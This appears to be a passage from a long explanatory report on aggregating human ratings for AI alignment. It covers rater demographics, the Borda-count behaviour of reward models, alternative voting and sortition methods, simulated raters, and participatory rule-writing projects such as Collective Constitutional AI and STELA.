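Developers who balance a rater pool by gender or ethnicity assume that these traits help predict how people will judge an answer. Disagreement within groups limits how accurate those predictions can be. Ali and colleagues measured this disagreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among raters with the amount expected if all the ratings were shuffled at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

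For toxicity, alpha was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among white raters and 0.44 among Black raters. An alpha of 0.38 means women disagreed with each other 62% as much as they would have if their ratings had nothing to do with the answers. All the raters had read the same definition of toxicity, and the prompts were about gender, where one might expect women to have the most in common.

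The odds ratio for gender leads to the same conclusion. If 60% of women call an answer toxic, the odds ratio implies that about 55% of men would too. Two women picked at random would then disagree about the answer 48% of the time, and a woman and a man 49% of the time, so knowing a rater's gender would hardly help predict the rating.

Most of the traits Ali and colleagues tested had no clear effect. Their analysis contains 70 comparisons between a group and a reference group, 14 for each of the five qualities, and only seven were statistically significant. Germans and Americans didn't differ significantly on any of the qualities. People aged 51 to 60 found answers less helpful than the youngest raters did, but people over 60 didn't, so a simple effect of age seems unlikely.

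Raters' backgrounds also explained very little of the variation in PluriHarms ratings, and values varied widely within each country in the survey behind Community Alignment. Some disagreement within groups comes from carelessness or confusion rather than from different values. Whatever its cause, this disagreement makes it hard for a developer to predict a rating from a rater's traits.

A trait that barely helps predict one person's ratings can still affect a trained model, because training responds to averages over thousands of ratings. Suppose women split evenly between two answers and men prefer the first by 55 to 45. A model fitted to the women's choices would score both answers equally, while one fitted to the men's would score the first higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. If a language model started out writing the two answers equally often, ideal fine-tuning on the men's scores would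 make it write the first about seven times as often as the second, with β (the number that controls how far the model may drift) set at 0.1. Real training is less exact, and the gaps Ali and colleagues measured were only a few points. Still, a developer can't dismiss a small group difference just because individuals vary more.

Detecting a small difference between groups' ratings takes far more people than the early rater pools contained. A researcher needs about 1,600 independent judgements from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 55%. A pool of 40 people could match the census on every trait and still lean strongly one way by chance. PRISM shows the same problem, since small panels chose worse models even when they were representative.

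Traits such as age are useful for checking whether a large pool of raters leaves out part of the population, or whether a finished model serves some people worse than others. They are a poor substitute for asking people what they think. If a pool has too few older raters, a developer can give more weight to the ones it has, but that assumes they judge answers as the missing raters would.

The usual traits leave out some relevant differences between raters. PRISM's standard questions cover age, gender, work, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion, English and country, and HUMAINE's groups are based on country, age, ethnicity and politics. Neither list includes health. Ruth, the imagined rater with epilepsy, would count in either project as a woman of a certain age and ethnicity, and replacing her with another woman who had the same recorded traits wouldn't change the pool's statistics.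 If the replacement had never had to tell an employer about an illness, she might well choose the kinder answer, which recommends telling the employer at the interview.

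## Combining disagreeing ratings and correcting an unrepresentative pool

Even a developer who recruited the right mix of raters would have to combine their conflicting choices into one score for each answer. The usual training method does this with a voting rule that nobody picked, under which an answer can win even though most raters prefer a different one.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

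Suppose 100 raters compare three answers to the same question. Sixty rank them A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. In a straight vote, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, but a reward model trained on all these comparisons gives B the highest score.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that such a model puts answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule from eighteenth-century France. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to their second choice and none to the last:

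| Answer | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 |

A rater gives an answer one point for each rival they prefer it to, so an answer's Borda total is the number of comparisons it wins. Bradley-Terry training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as their Borda totals. In this example, the best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. Under these scores, 58% of raters would choose B over A, but 60% actually chose A.

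If the developer removes C, A wins by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Fine-tuning magnifies the reversal. Suppose β is 0.1 and the starting model writes A and B equally often. Without C in the data, the ideal fine-tuned model would write A about 58 times as often as B. With C included, it would write B about 21 times as often as A.

C has this effect because every rater places it directly below B, as they might place a slightly worse copy of B. B therefore gains a win over C from all 100 raters, while A gains one from only 60. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists among the Borda count's known weaknesses that adding similar options can change the winner. AI training seems especially exposed to this problem because the candidates often come from a single model that writes many near-copies of the same answer.

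There is a case for B's victory, since nobody ranks B last, while 40 people rank A last. The Borda count tends to favour compromises like this. If the 40 consider A dangerous and the 60 barely distinguish A from B, then B is probably the better answer. But if the 60 care deeply and the 40 don't, B probably isn't the better answer, even though the rankings are the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that helps school students apply to university. Most of its customers are well off and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices removes the information, as would a simple majority vote. This saves the majority a little reading but hurts poorer students a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always identify, from choices alone, which answer brings the most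 benefit on average. A developer would also need to know how much each choice matters to people, which Whitfill and Slocum tried to measure by asking raters to name an amount of money.

The Borda count also rewards tactical voting. If 21 of the 60 pretend to like C more than B, B's total falls to 119 and A wins with 120. Paid raters usually have no reason to vote tactically and can't see how others are voting, but people who vote on a public website and care about the result might do it.

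### How far the result applies

The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers appears equally often, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real training does not exactly meet any of these conditions.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, examine the common case in which only one person judges each pair. They prove that if one answer beats all its rivals in the recorded comparisons, the reward model will give it the highest score, and they offer this as a reason the training works well in practice. But the recorded winner of each pair is then just one person's choice. Suppose a different, randomly chosen rater judges each of the three pairs in the example. B beats both rivals 40% of the time, and A does so 36% of the time. In the other 24%, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three get the same score. B therefore gets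 the highest score more often than A, even though the population prefers A to B.

Reward models also learn from thousands of prompts at once. If many of them raise the same disagreement, the single votes will add up to something close to the pooled percentages, so the Borda problem probably returns.

When several people judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote on it before training. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat. A beats two, B beats one and C beats none, so A wins. This fixes the example but discards the size of each majority. It also can't help when the majorities form a cycle. If a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then each answer loses to another by two to one, and no set of scores can reflect all three results.

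A reward model that isn't flexible enough can contradict a unanimous preference. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat written principles, such as helpfulness, as the voters. They prove that some simple kinds of reward model can score one answer below another that is worse by every principle. In their example, two principles disagree about every pair of answers except one, and the two answers in that pair are nearly identical. The model that fits all the pairs best uses its limited flexibility on the disputed ones and ranks the undisputed pair backwards. For the simplest reward models, they also prove that, under certain conditions, this can't happen if the training pairs evenly cover every kind of difference between answers, so choosing pairs carefully might help. These results apply to idealised models, and it is unknown how often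 a large reward model makes the same mistake.

### Choosing the rule on purpose

The same 100 rankings produce different results under different rules. The row about the worst-off group assumes that raters' satisfaction is proportional to their Borda points.

| Rule | What the model would write |
|---|---|
| Usual reward model (Borda count) | B |
| Majority vote on each pair first (Copeland rule) | A |
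| A jury chosen by the developer | A or B, depending on who gets the seats |
| Do the best for the worst-off group | A a third of the time, B two thirds |
| Match the share of first choices | A 60% of the time, B 40% |

**Choosing a jury.** *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) trains a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new comment. The person running the system chooses the jury's makeup, for example six women and six men, divided equally among four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly fills the seats with matching raters, predicts their votes and combines the results into a verdict. It also shows who disagreed and the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

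Eighteen moderators of online communities used it to design juries for judging whether comments were toxic. Their juries gave non-white people 2.9 times as many seats as the dataset would have by default, and non-binary people 31.5 times as many. This changed 14% of the verdicts. The method's predictions of individual jurors' ratings had an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model.

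The method makes the choice of voters visible, but someone still has to choose them, and a company could fill the jury with people who agree with it. The method also needs a record of who gave each rating, including any trait the developer wants to reserve a seat for.

**Protecting the worst-off group.** *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for protecting minorities without asking raters which group they belong to. The method starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. It then retrains each model on the choices of its assigned raters and repeats both steps until the groups stabilise. During fine-tuning, it repeatedly identifies the group that the language model serves worst and adjusts the language model in that group's favour.

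They first measured what happens with a single reward model. GPT-4 played raters from two groups with conflicting tastes, and the researchers varied the sizes of the groups:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the minority's loss in accuracy already occurs when the majority outnumbers it two to one. Accuracy below 50% means the reward model usually scores the answer the minority rejected higher than the one it chose. The groups were simulated and designed to disagree, so real minorities would probably lose less.

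In one test of the full method, the minority preferred the new model's answers to the original model's 60% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on a ten-to-one pool with a single reward model. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the method seems to have learned from an evenly split pool. With an even split, the single reward model reached 52%. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that the protection weakens as the minority's share of the pool shrinks, so a developer still has to recruit the people it wants to protect. The rule can also give a small group with extreme preferences a lot of power. For example, if ten people rejected every answer that mentioned vaccines, they would be the worst-off group until the model stopped mentioning vaccines.

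A model can also give different answers at different times, in proportion to how many people favour each one. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that the usual fine-tuning method, without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, always produces whichever of two answers has 50.1% support. A tiny change in opinion can therefore switch the model entirely to the other answer.

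Their alternative estimates the size of each camp from the pairwise percentages. People whose favourite is A prefer it to everything else, so their share can't exceed A's worst result against any rival. In the example, that limit is 60% for A, 40% for B and zero for C. These limits add up to 100%, so the shares must equal them. Usually the percentages only narrow the possibilities, and the method looks for a mixture that is reasonably fair to all of them. The shares depend only on first choices, so they don't reflect that everybody finds B acceptable.

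A mixture suits questions of taste, such as what to cook or how to begin a speech. It suits the epilepsy question less well, because each user acts on the one answer they get, and giving 40% of users the minority's advice doesn't ensure that it reaches the users it is right for.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range indicates that raters disagreed or that the standards they applied conflicted. They tested this on Anthropic's early data, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of ratings scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). When one version of the new model ranked answers by the bottom of their range, the figure fell to 13%, and its accuracy on helpfulness was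 only two points lower than the standard model's. Ranking answers this way might also protect the people who object most to an answer when the disagreement is between people, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Drawing a representative panel by lottery

Every rule in the table starts from the ratings the developer has. If young graduates supplied most of those ratings, the result will mostly reflect their opinions, even if the rule is fair.

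Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, borrow a method from citizens' assemblies, which often choose members by sortition. The organisers set quotas so that the panel resembles the population. A computer works out which panels of volunteers would meet all the quotas and how likely each panel should be, and the organisers then draw one at random. The algorithm that Sana and colleagues use makes the lowest chance of selection among the volunteers as high as possible, then does the same for the next lowest, and so on. Each volunteer's resulting chance of being on the panel is called their inclusion probability.

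If a pool has 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates, but 40% of the population are graduates, a panel of ten needs four graduates and six non-graduates to match the population. Each graduate in the pool then has a 4 in 80 chance of selection (0.05), and each non-graduate has a 6 in 20 chance (0.3).

The developer can use the lottery to draw a hard panel of ten people and train only on their ratings. Or it can use soft weights, keeping all 100 people and weighting each person's ratings by their inclusion probability, so a non-graduate counts six times as much as a graduate. The graduates' weights add up to 4 and the non-graduates' to 6, so non-graduates have 60% of the influence instead of 20%.

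This could easily change the result. If 30% of graduates and 70% of non-graduates prefer answer A to answer B, A gets 38% of the unweighted vote but 54% of the weighted one. A hard panel would also give A 54% on average, but with only ten people, about a quarter of possible panels would have a majority for B. Soft weights avoid this dependence on which panel is drawn, but they rely so heavily on the 20 non-graduates that the weighted average is only about as precise as one from 50 equally weighted raters.

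Neither version can add anyone to the pool, so the 20 non-graduates still stand in for all those who never signed up.

### What the lottery changed

Sana and colleagues tried both methods on the ratings in PRISM. They set quotas for US adults on seven traits: age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. The largest panel that could meet them all had 145 people. Each quota covers only one trait, so a panel could have the right number of women and of people over 65 but hardly any women over 65.

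They then fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions based on a set of principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write, and ranked the models' answers by how well they fitted those principles. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter models in Borda points, which range from 0 for always coming last among the five models to 4 for always coming first. The fifth model, which had no fine-tuning, scored 1.49.

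| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Full pool with soft weights | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Full pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |

The hard-panel model beat the full-pool model in 61.8% of comparisons, and the soft-weight model beat it in 52.0%. The order was the same at all three sizes.

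Representativeness probably doesn't explain most of the 145-person hard panel's advantage over the full, unrepresentative pool, which was more than ten times as large. Sana and colleagues prove that, averaged over all possible panels, training on a hard panel has exactly the same objective as training with soft weights. If representativeness explained the hard panel's success, soft weights should have done about as well, but they barely beat the full pool.

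One possible explanation is luck, since the researchers drew only one panel and another 145 people might have produced a better or worse model. Their margins of error cover variation in the AI judge's rankings but not variation between panels.

Repetition is another possible explanation. Every model trained for the same number of steps, enough for two passes through the full pool's data but about 20 through the hard panel's and 12 through the US sample's. The models trained on these two smaller datasets ranked first and second. Sana and colleagues retrained both for fewer steps, so that training changed each model about as much as it had changed the full-pool model, and the order stayed the same. The hard-panel model still scored 2.44 after about 12 passes, so repetition is unlikely to explain everything. A model trained in the same way on ratings from a random panel of 145 people would have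 been the most useful comparison, but the five models didn't include one.

Part of the small gain from soft weights could come solely from limiting the influence of prolific raters. In the unweighted baseline, each person's influence grows with the number of comparisons they supplied, which both panel methods also prevent.

The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest, since only 56 of its 145 members took part in PRISM from the United States. Another 27 took part from Britain, and a British rater can match the US figures for age, education and religion without sharing American views on guns or health insurance. GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and judged the answers, so the experiment can't show whether Americans would prefer the hard-panel model.

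### Asking a model to play the missing raters

If a pool contains no older Black women, a developer could ask a language model to answer as one. This costs almost nothing, and Amin and colleagues found that models can estimate women's average view of a comment quite well. But two studies from 2026 suggest the method works worst for the groups a developer would most want to add.

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) asked 23 open models to rate how offensive Reddit comments are, how polite work emails are and how intimate tweets are. Each model chose among five ratings, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each one. They then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely these probabilities matched the ratings of people from a particular group.

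When given no description of the rater, the models best matched the ratings of white and college-educated people. Among models not yet trained to follow instructions, the match was 0.089 better for white raters than for Black raters, equivalent to more than a third of the ratings being off by one step. In instruction-trained models, the gap was 0.047. The models matched men's and women's ratings about equally well.

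Describing the rater tended to widen these gaps. It moved the instruction-trained models closer to majority groups and further from minority groups, especially on offensiveness. Combining two traits, such as race and gender, made this worse. The description seemed to have little effect on average across all groups because the gains and losses cancelled out.

When a model is given a rater's gender, its predictions can understate disagreement within that group. Four women rated a comment about men making laws on women's bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle rating and one found it very offensive. When the researchers told a large Llama model that the rater was a woman, it assigned 84% probability to "not offensive at all" and almost none to "very offensive". Four people are too few to represent women's views, and the texts in the study averaged only about six ratings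 each.

In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested five smaller open models with every combination of up to nine rater traits in the prompt. They measured agreement with individual raters on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Short descriptions sometimes helped. On toxic comments, a Mistral model's agreement rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave the rater's politics and whether they were LGBTQ. Listing all eight traits never gave the best agreement on that task. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no description, and naming the rater's race cut one model's agreement from 0.244 to 0.101.

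The gains are probably somewhat overstated. Eight traits can form 255 combinations, and the best of them will look good partly by chance. A developer simulating a missing group also couldn't tell which combination to use, because finding out requires real ratings from that group.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that naming a rater's race improved two models' agreement with raters on offensive comments, the task on which Occhipinti and colleagues found the greatest harm to minorities. Both findings can be right, because if most raters are white, a description that improves agreement with white raters can raise overall agreement even while lowering agreement with Black raters.

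Both studies asked for ratings of single texts, so simulated choices between two chatbot answers might turn out differently. But a simulated rater can draw only on the text the model was trained on. If prompted to answer as a woman with epilepsy, it might reproduce what such women have written online, or what other people imagine about them. Its answer couldn't include what happened to Ruth after her interview if she had never told anyone.

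### Whether quotas capture values

As the previous section showed, demographic traits predict individual ratings poorly. Two people can match on all seven of Sana and colleagues' traits and still disagree about almost everything a chatbot might say. Sana and colleagues accept this, calling quotas "imperfect proxies for values".

A defender of quotas can reply that they have the more modest purpose of stopping a developer from leaving out most of a population without noticing. The lottery also gives people with unrecorded traits a chance of selection, which quotas can't do. But a random draw may still select nobody with a rare condition such as epilepsy. A quota for epilepsy would solve that problem, but every extra quota makes a suitable panel harder to find, and quotas on seven traits had already limited this one to 145 people from a pool of nearly 1,400.

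A developer could instead set quotas for values, by asking volunteers about religion, authority or free speech and choosing a pool whose answers match those in a national survey. This would come closer to what the critics want, though it would still miss knowledge that comes from experience, such as what Ruth learned after her interview.

### Whether majorities deserve to win

A representative pool would also pass on the population's mistakes and prejudices. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that aggregated preferences are the wrong target for that reason. They point out that roughly 30% of adults worldwide believe a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly, and that majorities in many countries reject homosexuality. A model that matched local opinion would have to accommodate such views.

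They propose a minimum standard that no majority could lower: the model should aim to give advice that works, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and the rule of law. Beyond that standard, they would let models adapt to local customs and to real differences in values, such as how much weight to give family or independence. To the objection that this is undemocratic, they reply that whether a process is legitimate is a separate question from whether its results are good. They add that in practice "aggregate preference" means the preferences of whichever raters the developer could afford to recruit.

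Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They cite a survey in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribes and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but people can agree with that statement and still strongly disapprove of the practice.

A bigger difficulty is that the floor doesn't clearly exclude the views Kazeev and Phan find most troubling. They note that hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and a model could recommend it sincerely. Competence might rule it out, given the evidence that it harms children, but only if someone has first decided to measure the child's welfare. Kazeev and Phan would choose the outcome based on the user's goal, which for a parent may be obedience. They also write that values such as gender roles have no external benchmark and "must be aggregated", so raters would still have to answer some of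 the hardest questions.

The argument is much stronger for facts. Votes can't make a drug combination safe, and a developer shouldn't let a representative panel overrule a pharmacist. Deciding whether to tell an employer about epilepsy involves both a factual question about what the law requires and a question of personal values about how much risk to accept for the sake of openness. A representative pool could help with the values question if raters judged it separately.

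The philosophers Schuster and Kilov doubt that aggregated ratings can justify a model's answers on contested moral questions or make those answers legitimate. A better pool of raters helps with one of these doubts more than the other.

A count of ratings justifies a moral answer only if the raters are likely to be right. A developer can check how often raters have been right about medical doses, but not about contested moral questions. A larger or more representative pool gives a better estimate of what people think. That estimate may be some evidence about what is right, but it can't settle the question.

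Representative sampling does more for legitimacy, since it removes the complaint that a company picked the raters. Coyne's authority role also requires the company to accept the raters' decision as binding, and a weighting formula doesn't commit it to that. Sana and colleagues selected their panel in 2026 from the records of a chatbot study that its members had joined in late 2023. The members never agreed to decide how a model should behave for everyone else, and they had no chance to ask what the other members thought. Without raters, though, the company's staff would make these decisions alone. Aggregated ratings can improve on that without meeting the standard of a legitimate public decision.

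## Gathering experience and stories instead of ratings alone

A preference rating lets people judge an answer but not add anything to it. *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (2023) criticizes rating work on stereotypes for a similar reason, since people can confirm that a statement is valid but can't give their own view of the subject. Several projects have let people contribute more, such as short rules, reasons given in a discussion, or accounts of their own lives. Someone then has to turn these contributions into a form that a model or a decision-maker can use, which can lose much of the original.

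### A constitution made of short statements

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) let members of the public write the principles that an AI rater would apply. They recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. They added this filter because trial runs without it had produced a lot of spam. It also excluded people who had paid no attention to chatbots from deciding how one should behave.

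The participants used Polis, an online platform where people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then reduced this material in four steps:

1. They removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant statements, and anything too badly worded to understand, though they rewrote statements where they could. This left 275.
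2. They scored each statement for agreement across groups. Software sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions, and the score was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other.
3. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own constitution contained. The cutoff turned out to be a score of 0.723.
4. They merged similar statements and reworded nearly all of them to begin "Choose the response that". The result was a constitution of 75 principles.

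The multiplication protects the smaller group, because a statement fails unless at least 72.3% of each group agrees with it. But it works against statements on subjects most people haven't thought about, since every "pass" lowers the share who agree. Suppose Ruth, the imagined rater with epilepsy, writes that the AI should report what people with an illness say happened after they told an employer. If 60% of each group agree, 5% disagree and 35% pass, the score is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Her statement fails even though its supporters outnumber its opponents twelve to one.

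Merging also removed some details. One participant wanted the AI to "show concern for all", keep its opinions to itself and stick with facts. The merged principle places facts above opinion but omits concern. It also leaves open whether a model should treat an experience like Ruth's as a fact or an opinion.

### How the public's model differed

About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, balance and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than warned against bad. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

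- On tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the two models did equally well.
- On a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories.
- Human raters found the models about equally helpful. Anthropic's constitution did slightly better on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.
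- The public's model matched Americans' answers to opinion surveys slightly less well, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum.

The last result seems odd for a model whose principles came from a representative sample. Huang and colleagues think the model declined to give opinions more often, which would fit the public's emphasis on impartiality. People with strong political views may still want a chatbot that keeps out of politics. But on the factual question of whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence, while the other model declined to answer.

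None of these tests measured how closely either model followed its constitution. Some principles, such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities," would also be hard to follow. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to settle conflicts between principles, and that people who agree on a general principle may disagree about how to apply it.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) add in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that voting on separate statements can miss the reasoning behind them. Ruth could write a rule, but the people voting on it wouldn't learn why she wanted it. If she wrote only "I told them at the interview, and then I never heard back," the moderators would probably remove it because it isn't about AI.

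### Group discussions about a chatbot's answers

A group discussion gives people more room to explain themselves. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) held eight online discussions with 44 Americans from four groups: women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians. The Google DeepMind researchers chose groups with a history of marginalisation because harmful answers may affect them most.

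Experts on hate speech first listed harmful themes for each group, and a language model generated conversations on those themes. The researchers picked six to ten conversations for each session. Participants scored every answer from 1 to 7 for appropriateness and wrote their reasons. They then spent 90 minutes discussing the answers with other members of their group and scored each answer again.

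In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a PhD scholarship. The chatbot rules them out because they have worked in industry for five years. A participant worried that this answer could put someone off higher education altogether. In another conversation, the chatbot explains the shortage of African Americans in technology by their lack of access to computers and the internet. A participant called this partly correct but said state administrations didn't provide Black schools with the same services.

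Two researchers turned comments like these into rules. For example, when someone said that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They merged similar rules from different sessions, and outside experts compared the merged rules with what participants had said. The final set had 38 rules.

Bergman and colleagues sorted these rules, and the rules written by three developers, into ten categories. The table shows the share of each ruleset that falls into each category. It omits three categories that contained few or none of the participants' rules. Some rules belong to more than one category.

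| Category | STELA | Claude (2023) | Sparrow (DeepMind) | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Humble | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Considerate | 13% | 16% | 4% | 0% |
| Factual | 11% | 2% | 8% | 7% |
| Harmless | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
| Honest | 11% | 16% | 21% | 0% |

The low figure for harmlessness doesn't show that these groups care less about harm than developers do. The researchers left out highly toxic answers to spare the participants, and every conversation was about speech concerning their group. People who never saw a chatbot explain how to build a weapon had little reason to propose a rule against it. Every group emphasized impartiality, which is better evidence of a real difference.

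The participants also repeatedly objected when the chatbot didn't support its claims. One said, "you should be able to pull a statistic from the internet." This complicates the idea that marginalised groups want less formal reasoning. They also wanted the chatbot not to dismiss or minimise a user's feelings or experience. Both requests are consistent with the view of Iris Marion Young, who defended storytelling as an addition to argument.

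However, the rules often left out what participants knew. Under some rules, the chatbot should point out when a social issue is nuanced and give users the information they need to understand it. These rules don't include what the participant said about Black schools, so a model would have to know it already.

*CALMA* (2025) points out that researchers chose the themes and conversations in advance. Bergman and colleagues reduced this problem by asking each group in its first session what was missing "based on your experience" and using the answers to prepare the second. They still say the process wasn't fully participatory, because participants didn't talk to the chatbot or write the rules.

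### Interviews about values

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used a chatbot to interview people one at a time. Their method, moral graph elicitation, tries to find out what people pay attention to when they make a choice that matters to them. They tested it on 500 Americans, who matched the population by age, sex and politics. It has three stages:

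1. The participant picks one of three difficult requests, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asks what an AI should consider when answering. If the participant replies with a slogan, it asks what good thing lies behind the slogan, or asks for a time when they lived by that value.
2. The chatbot summarises the value on a card with a title and a list of things to attend to. The participant can edit the card until it seems right.
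3. The participant reads three short stories, also by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moves from one participant's value to another's. After each story, they say whether the person became wiser.

When most people agree that a change made someone wiser, the method draws an arrow from the old value to the new one. The 500 interviews typically took about 15 minutes each and produced 85 values and 100 arrows.

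PageRank, the algorithm that Google originally used to rank web pages, then picks the winning values by following the arrows. Suppose 30 people judge value B wiser than value A, and 10 others judge value C wiser than B. Counting votes puts B first by 30 to 10, but PageRank puts C first because B's score counts toward C's.

This could help people with uncommon experience. Klingefjord and colleagues found 60 interviews in which the participant had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value in these interviews, "informed autonomy", came up in 22% of them, or about 13. As they added more participants' judgements, this value rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly under a count of votes. No one had to decide beforehand who was an expert. But the test followed only one value on one question, so it is weak evidence that the method finds expertise.

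GPT-4's role is a more serious weakness. The researchers instructed it to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so a "yes" may mean only that the story was well told. In the example above, 10 people who liked one story could overturn the judgement of 30. Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by writing stories in both directions for the same two values and showing each to different people.

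The researchers criticise the principles in *Collective Constitutional AI* as vague, but the values they gathered may also be rather general. When they showed participants values from all three requests, people chose those from a different request about as often as those from their own (38.3% and 38.2%). The researchers take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations, but it could also mean that many of them would suit almost any situation.

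About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 75% said they had gained respect for the others. Participants also rated the process above two Polis exercises that the researchers ran for comparison.

Ruth would do better here than on Polis, because the interviewer might ask her for a personal story. But the other participants would see only her card, which might read "warnings from people who have been through this". The stories shown to them would be about fictional people. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that a later version could use real stories from the interviews.

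### Checking the summary with the speaker

A summary can misrepresent the person whose views it summarises, so it matters who checks it. Tessler and colleagues describe another system, the Habermas Machine, in which each member of a small group writes a paragraph about a political question. A language model drafts many possible group statements and predicts how each member would rank them. The group sees the drafts with the most predicted support. Members can criticise the winning draft, and the model then revises it.

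| Method | What people contribute | Result | Who checks the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Short statements and votes | 75 principles | The researchers |
| STELA | Scores, reasons and discussion | 38 rules | The researchers and outside experts |
| Moral graph elicitation | Interviews and judgements of fictional stories | 85 values and 100 arrows | Each participant, for their own value |
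| Habermas Machine | Opinions and criticisms | One statement per group | The participants |

In experiments, people preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators. Tessler and colleagues write that after the round of criticism, the statements gave minority views more than their proportional weight. Sharoff notes that the people who used the system tended to move towards the majority's position. Both can be true, because a statement can mention a dissenter's point without persuading anyone. The system also looks for common ground, so an experience that only one member has had may stay in the statement only if the others endorse it.

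Some newer projects ask communities to judge models rather than write rules for them. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), representatives of five African communities each rated 40 AI-generated stories made for their own community. Each community then held three group discussions in which the representatives explained where they agreed and disagreed. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes a test for health chatbots. Community members help create the test data and work with experts on how to judge the answers. These projects keep people's reasons alongside their ratings, but the reasons affect a model only if its developer acts on the results.

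### Real experiences with an invented narrator

None of these methods lets a participant's own story reach a wide audience. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (Overney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do this during a school boundary dispute in a US district with about 50,000 students. The researchers had 2,480 personal accounts from surveys and meetings, far more than most residents would read.

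One language model split each account into scenes (what happened) and themes (what the speaker made of it). Another combined three to five accounts on the same subject into a story with one first-person narrator and links to the original words. Human reviewers dropped 66 of the 190 stories it wrote and edited 44, which left 124 for the district's website. The processing cost around $250.

Researchers checked 20 of the stories and found the narrator's voice believable 97% of the time, but judged the citations correct only 55% of the time. Readers opened a citation in only about 12% of active visits to the site, so few would notice such errors.

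Overney and colleagues then ran an experiment with 198 parents from across the United States. Each parent read four accounts about changing school boundaries, two in favour and two against. One group read stories made mostly of experiences, another read stories mostly of opinions, a third read a mixture, and a fourth read lightly edited excerpts from what residents had said.

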